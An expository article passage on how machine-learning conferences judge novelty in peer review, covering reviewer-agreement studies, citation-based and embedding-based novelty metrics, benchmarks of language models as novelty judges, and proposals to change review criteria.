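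| Score | Papers | Correlation with later citations (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| Incremental or different | Accepted | 0.16 ± 0.05 |
| Reviewer's confidence | Accepted | 0.25 ± 0.05 |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 ± 0.04 |

Accepted papers that reviewers called different tended to be slightly more influential, but the correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in influence. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than either judgment of the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which are also easier to build on.

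The near-zero correlation for quality understates how well reviewers judge it, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores and a correlation usually shrinks when the range is narrow. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, quality scores were weakly correlated with citations. Reviewers therefore seem better at identifying weak papers than at ranking good ones. But one rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations measure use, and a highly original paper can go uncited for years.

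*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) examined what reviewers wrote about novelty in 182 submissions to ICLR 2025. Reviewers of the same paper reached the same conclusion about its novelty 62.8% of the time. The sample favors papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length. These papers may have been unusually controversial, so agreement on ordinary papers could be higher.

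Why reviewers disagreed is more informative than the percentage. Some looked for a new method and others for a new application, so they could agree on the facts and still reach opposite verdicts. In one case, reviewers who knew the history of protein design recognized earlier work on recombination techniques, while others thought the techniques were new. Knowing the earlier work would settle this second kind of disagreement, but settling the first requires deciding which kind of novelty the conference wants.

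Reviewers may also let their general opinion of a paper influence their view of its novelty. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate technical and empirical novelty separately. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) selected the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each scale from papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. Papers rated high were accepted and papers rated low were rejected in 93.5% of cases on the technical scale and 97.0% on the empirical one.

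Liu and Zhai conclude that the ratings mix novelty with quality. The match between ratings and decisions doesn't prove this alone, because it would also appear if reviewers judged novelty accurately and the conference gave it a lot of weight. The comparison also leaves out the middle of the scale, where most of the difficult cases are. Still, it shows that these ratings can't safely be treated as a pure measure of novelty.

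### "Integration of existing components"

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from reviewers' remarks about originality. One ICLR 2026 reviewer described a paper on 3D object detection as "procedural integration of existing components (YOLOE + CLIP + GPT-4V + SAM2)" and added that it had no new way of learning and no analytical insight.

The first part of that criticism would matter little under the NeurIPS guidelines, which allow combinations of existing techniques. The second part is more serious. If the paper really gave no reason for joining those four models and no analysis of what each contributed, it would also fall short at NeurIPS. The researchers could respond by showing, for example, that one model corrects a particular error made by another.

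A review of a different paper, *NoLoRA*, is easier to check. The reviewer called its proposal extremely close to NEAT, a 2025 method, and said both replace the same linear step with a nonlinear one. CVPR asks for this kind of evidence. Anyone can compare the two formulas, whereas a list of familiar components doesn't show that somebody has combined them before.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a remark is praise or criticism. A reviewer wrote that the contribution of *Temporal-Oriented Recipe* was the "novel combination and empirical validation of existing techniques" rather than a new method. At NeurIPS, that sentence could have been an argument for acceptance. The language model that sorted the remarks for Sternlicht and colleagues classified it as criticism, but a doctoral student who checked a sample took it as praise. The rest of the review supports the model's classification, since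 the reviewer went on to call the components established and suggested that people might see the work as large-scale engineering.

These examples come from a collection that Sternlicht and colleagues made for another purpose, so they don't show how common the complaint is.

### Measuring novelty from citations and text

An automatic measure would at least apply the same standard to every paper. Some measures use citations, as in the study by Uzzi and colleagues of unusual pairs of journals. Others compare the text of a paper with earlier work. A common method uses a language model to turn each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that papers with similar meanings lie close together. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest earlier paper:

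novelty(*P*) = min *d*(*P*, *Q*),

where *Q* runs over all papers in the comparison pool.

Suppose the three closest papers to a new colorization paper are at distances of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. Its novelty score is the smallest distance, 0.25. If someone adds an exact copy of the paper to the pool, the score correctly falls to 0. But if someone instead adds five papers at a distance of 0.28, each containing a different one of the paper's five ideas, the score stays at 0.25 even though none of those ideas is new anymore.

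Other systems break a paper into separate claims and look for each one in earlier work, or ask a language model for a verdict. To compare them, Liu and Zhai avoided the question of how novel a paper really is. They changed only the pool and checked whether the score moved in the right direction, according to three principles, or axioms:

- Redundancy: a paper should look less novel when the pool contains more of its content.
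- Relevance: it should look more novel when the pool comes from a more distant subject.
- Time: it should look less novel when the pool consists of later work.

The benchmark, published in April 2026, has 100 sampled papers on each of ten research topics. Liu and Zhai tested ten systems, eight of them on the full set of principles. The table shows four of these systems, with the percentage of papers for which each moved in the right direction. A tie counts as a failure.

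| Change to the pool | Nearest distance | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100 | 73 | 70 | 28 |
| Add a paraphrased copy | 99 | 49 | 73 | 26 |
| Scatter a quarter of the claims through other papers | 66 | 43 | 50 | 24 |
| Use papers from a distant subject | 100 | 46 | 89 | 29 |
| Replace the latest earlier papers with ones published afterwards | 42 | 31 | 40 | 17 |

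NovaScore checks individual claims, while the other two named systems give language models information about related papers. The AI Scientist judge ran on only three topics because of its cost. The simple distance did best in every row, though it is weak on scattered claims, as the example above suggests. No system handled the last change reliably.

The system RAG-Novelty rarely reacted even to an exact copy, yet its scores had the highest correlation with ICLR reviewers' novelty ratings, at 0.69 for technical novelty. The correlation hardly changed when Liu and Zhai gave it a summary of literature related to a different, randomly chosen paper, so it evidently rated the title and abstract without using the summary. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. A system can therefore imitate reviewers' ratings without checking whether anything is new.

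Real overlap was harder to detect than artificial overlap. Liu and Zhai found 197 pairs in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the pool lowered the nearest-distance score in only 25% of the pairs. In the rest, the score stayed the same because another paper was already closer. The named work typically ranked eighth among the nearest papers, so a measure based on the 20 nearest would have included it more often.

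A more structured use of language models looks promising. OpenNovelty writes an assessment and cites the earlier papers that support it. On 100 papers from two topics, it identified every exact copy, nearly all paraphrases and about 77% of the cases with scattered claims. It raised no false alarms on 99 papers whose pools had not changed.

Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure, as Liu and Zhai acknowledge. Recombination is a particular problem because a system that checks claims one at a time will find nothing new in a paper if every claim has a precedent, even if nobody had put those claims together before. Such a system could help a reviewer find the precedents, but someone still has to judge the combination.

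### Language models as judges of novelty

In *NovBench*, also from April 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models can write the novelty part of a review. They took 1,684 papers from the 2023 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, gave 19 models the novelty claims from each paper's introduction, and compared the models' comments with those of human reviewers.

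The benchmark has four measures. Relevance, on a scale from 1 to 5, describes how well the comments match the introduction. Coverage is the share of the reviewers' points that also appear in the model's comments. Clarity combines keywords, sentence length and fluency. Correctness compares the mix of positive, neutral and negative comments:

correctness = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ|,

where *p* is the model's share of each kind and *t* the reviewers' share. If reviewers made 60% positive, 10% neutral and 30% negative comments, and a model made 70%, 20% and 10%, its correctness is 1 − ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.8.

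The best coverage of any model was 0.27, which means it missed nearly three quarters of what reviewers had raised. The best correctness was 0.72, but a model could get a perfect score by praising exactly what the reviewers criticized and criticizing what they praised, as long as the proportions of praise and criticism matched. Relevance is also a flawed measure. Human reviewers scored only 2.79, below GPT-4o's 3.70, because they draw on their knowledge of the field instead of restating the introduction. Most of the papers in *NovBench* had been accepted, so it can't show whether a model would recognize an unoriginal one.

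Afzal and colleagues got much better results with a system that retrieves related papers and compares them step by step. It agreed with human reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75.3% of the time, more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. However, the researchers designed its prompts after studying the same 182 papers they tested it on. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, condensed the human reviews and judged whether the two agreed, which could also have raised the agreement rate. Three doctoral students who compared a sample of assessments preferred the system's to the human ones in 36% of cases and called 41% a tie, which is more independent support for the system but a less dramatic result.

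Agreement was 24.7% with a simple prompt and rose to 71.5% with the researchers' own prompt, before they added the other steps. A verdict may therefore depend heavily on how the prompt is worded.

Sternlicht and colleagues studied that dependence in October 2026. They selected 154 highly rated ICLR 2026 papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and 145 rejected papers with the opposite pattern of reviews. They also had a language model generate 154 ideas in the same research areas, which they assumed would be less novel than the praised papers. Six language models then judged the ideas one at a time or in pairs.

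The six models scored between 61 and 81 out of 100 when judging the human papers one at a time. The test was meant to be easy, since the papers came from opposite ends of the ratings.

A larger problem was that the judge's verdict could change with the prompt. One prompt said that reviewers at a leading AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On pairs of a human and a generated idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the second prompt. It changed its verdict on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8%). At least one of its two verdicts on each of those 86 pairs must be wrong, even if some of the labels were wrong too.

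No model was stable throughout. On pairs of human papers, the same change of prompt shifted GPT-5.4's results by only about 7 points but Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. On generated ideas, GPT-5.4 was the less stable of the two, so anyone who had chosen it for its stability on published papers would have chosen the wrong model for that task.

Showing the judge related papers sometimes made its assessments worse. In one case, a judge agreed with reviewers that an idea joining two concepts was novel. After seeing one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Black attributes the same mistake to human reviewers. A search tool can encourage it, because finding precedents for the parts is much easier than establishing that nobody has combined them.

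People can still do better than the models on some of these comparisons. A computer science professor judged 30 pairs, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, without knowing which ideas were generated. The professor chose the human idea every time, taking about five hours in total. This is only one expert, but the result suggests that the labels on the difficult pairs were mostly sound. The six judges had to be models trained before the papers were submitted, so newer models may be more accurate. Anyone relying on a newer model should first check whether its verdicts change when the wording does.

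CVPR reviewers may not use such systems on submissions, because the 2026 rules forbid them to give a language model any part of a paper. A violation can bring a two-year ban on submitting. A conference could run an approved system itself and give reviewers a list of similar papers without a verdict on novelty. Reviewers would then have the references that CVPR requires when they claim that something "has been done before".

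### Proposals to change the criterion

One proposal is for reviewers to judge only whether the work is sound. In *How to constructively review a research paper*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that reviewers can, at least in principle, check correctness when they read a paper, but can only predict its impact. He considers novelty fundamentally subjective. The journal *PLoS One* already asks reviewers to assess only correctness and leaves readers to decide what matters.

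A conference with limited space can't simply copy this. If it receives 20,000 papers, finds 10,000 of them sound and has room for 5,000, it still has to leave out half of the sound ones. It could acknowledge how little reviewers can tell and choose among those by lottery, but acceptance would then show only that a paper was sound. It could also publish all 10,000 online and select only the talks, but hiring committees might then start counting talks instead of papers.

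Narayanan thinks reviewers overvalue novelty partly because of careers. In his view, novelty in practice often means cleverness, which matters more to the people who evaluate researchers than to readers. He does think the criterion has a legitimate purpose, which is to encourage methods that help others make discoveries.

Trevor Darrell's proposal to drop the absolute requirement for novelty is less drastic, since reviewers could still reward an original paper. But without the requirement, a selective conference would have to rely more on significance, and the 2014 data give little reason to think reviewers can predict which good papers will be influential. Reviewers might also rely on benchmark scores, which look objective, and this would strengthen the incentive to chase half-point gains.

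With contribution types, reviewers still look for novelty, but what counts as novel depends on the type. An applied colorization paper can succeed by solving an archive's problem, without offering a new theory of learning. But contribution types don't increase the number of papers a conference can accept. An area chair with one place left may have to choose between a sound canopy-height paper and a sound proof, and the guidelines give no common scale for comparing them. Researchers may also choose the type they expect to be easiest, whatever their paper is about.

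Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score clarity, rigor, significance and originality separately, and that the program committee decide how to combine the scores. When reviewers combine the scores themselves, they can agree on every score and still differ in how strongly they recommend a paper. Suppose two reviewers both give a paper 9 for rigor, 7 for significance and 4 for originality. If one counts originality as half of the total and the other two as a quarter each, the result is 6.0. If the other reviewer counts rigor as half instead, the result is 7.25. On the 2014 scale, 6 meant marginally above the threshold and 7 meant a good paper.

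Common weights would remove that kind of disagreement, but reviewers could still disagree about whether the paper deserves a 4 for originality. A conference could measure how much the change helps by repeating the two-committee experiment. Both committees would give half of the papers a single overall score and score each quality separately for the other half. If separate scores reduced the share of split decisions, the conference would have a reason to use them for every paper.
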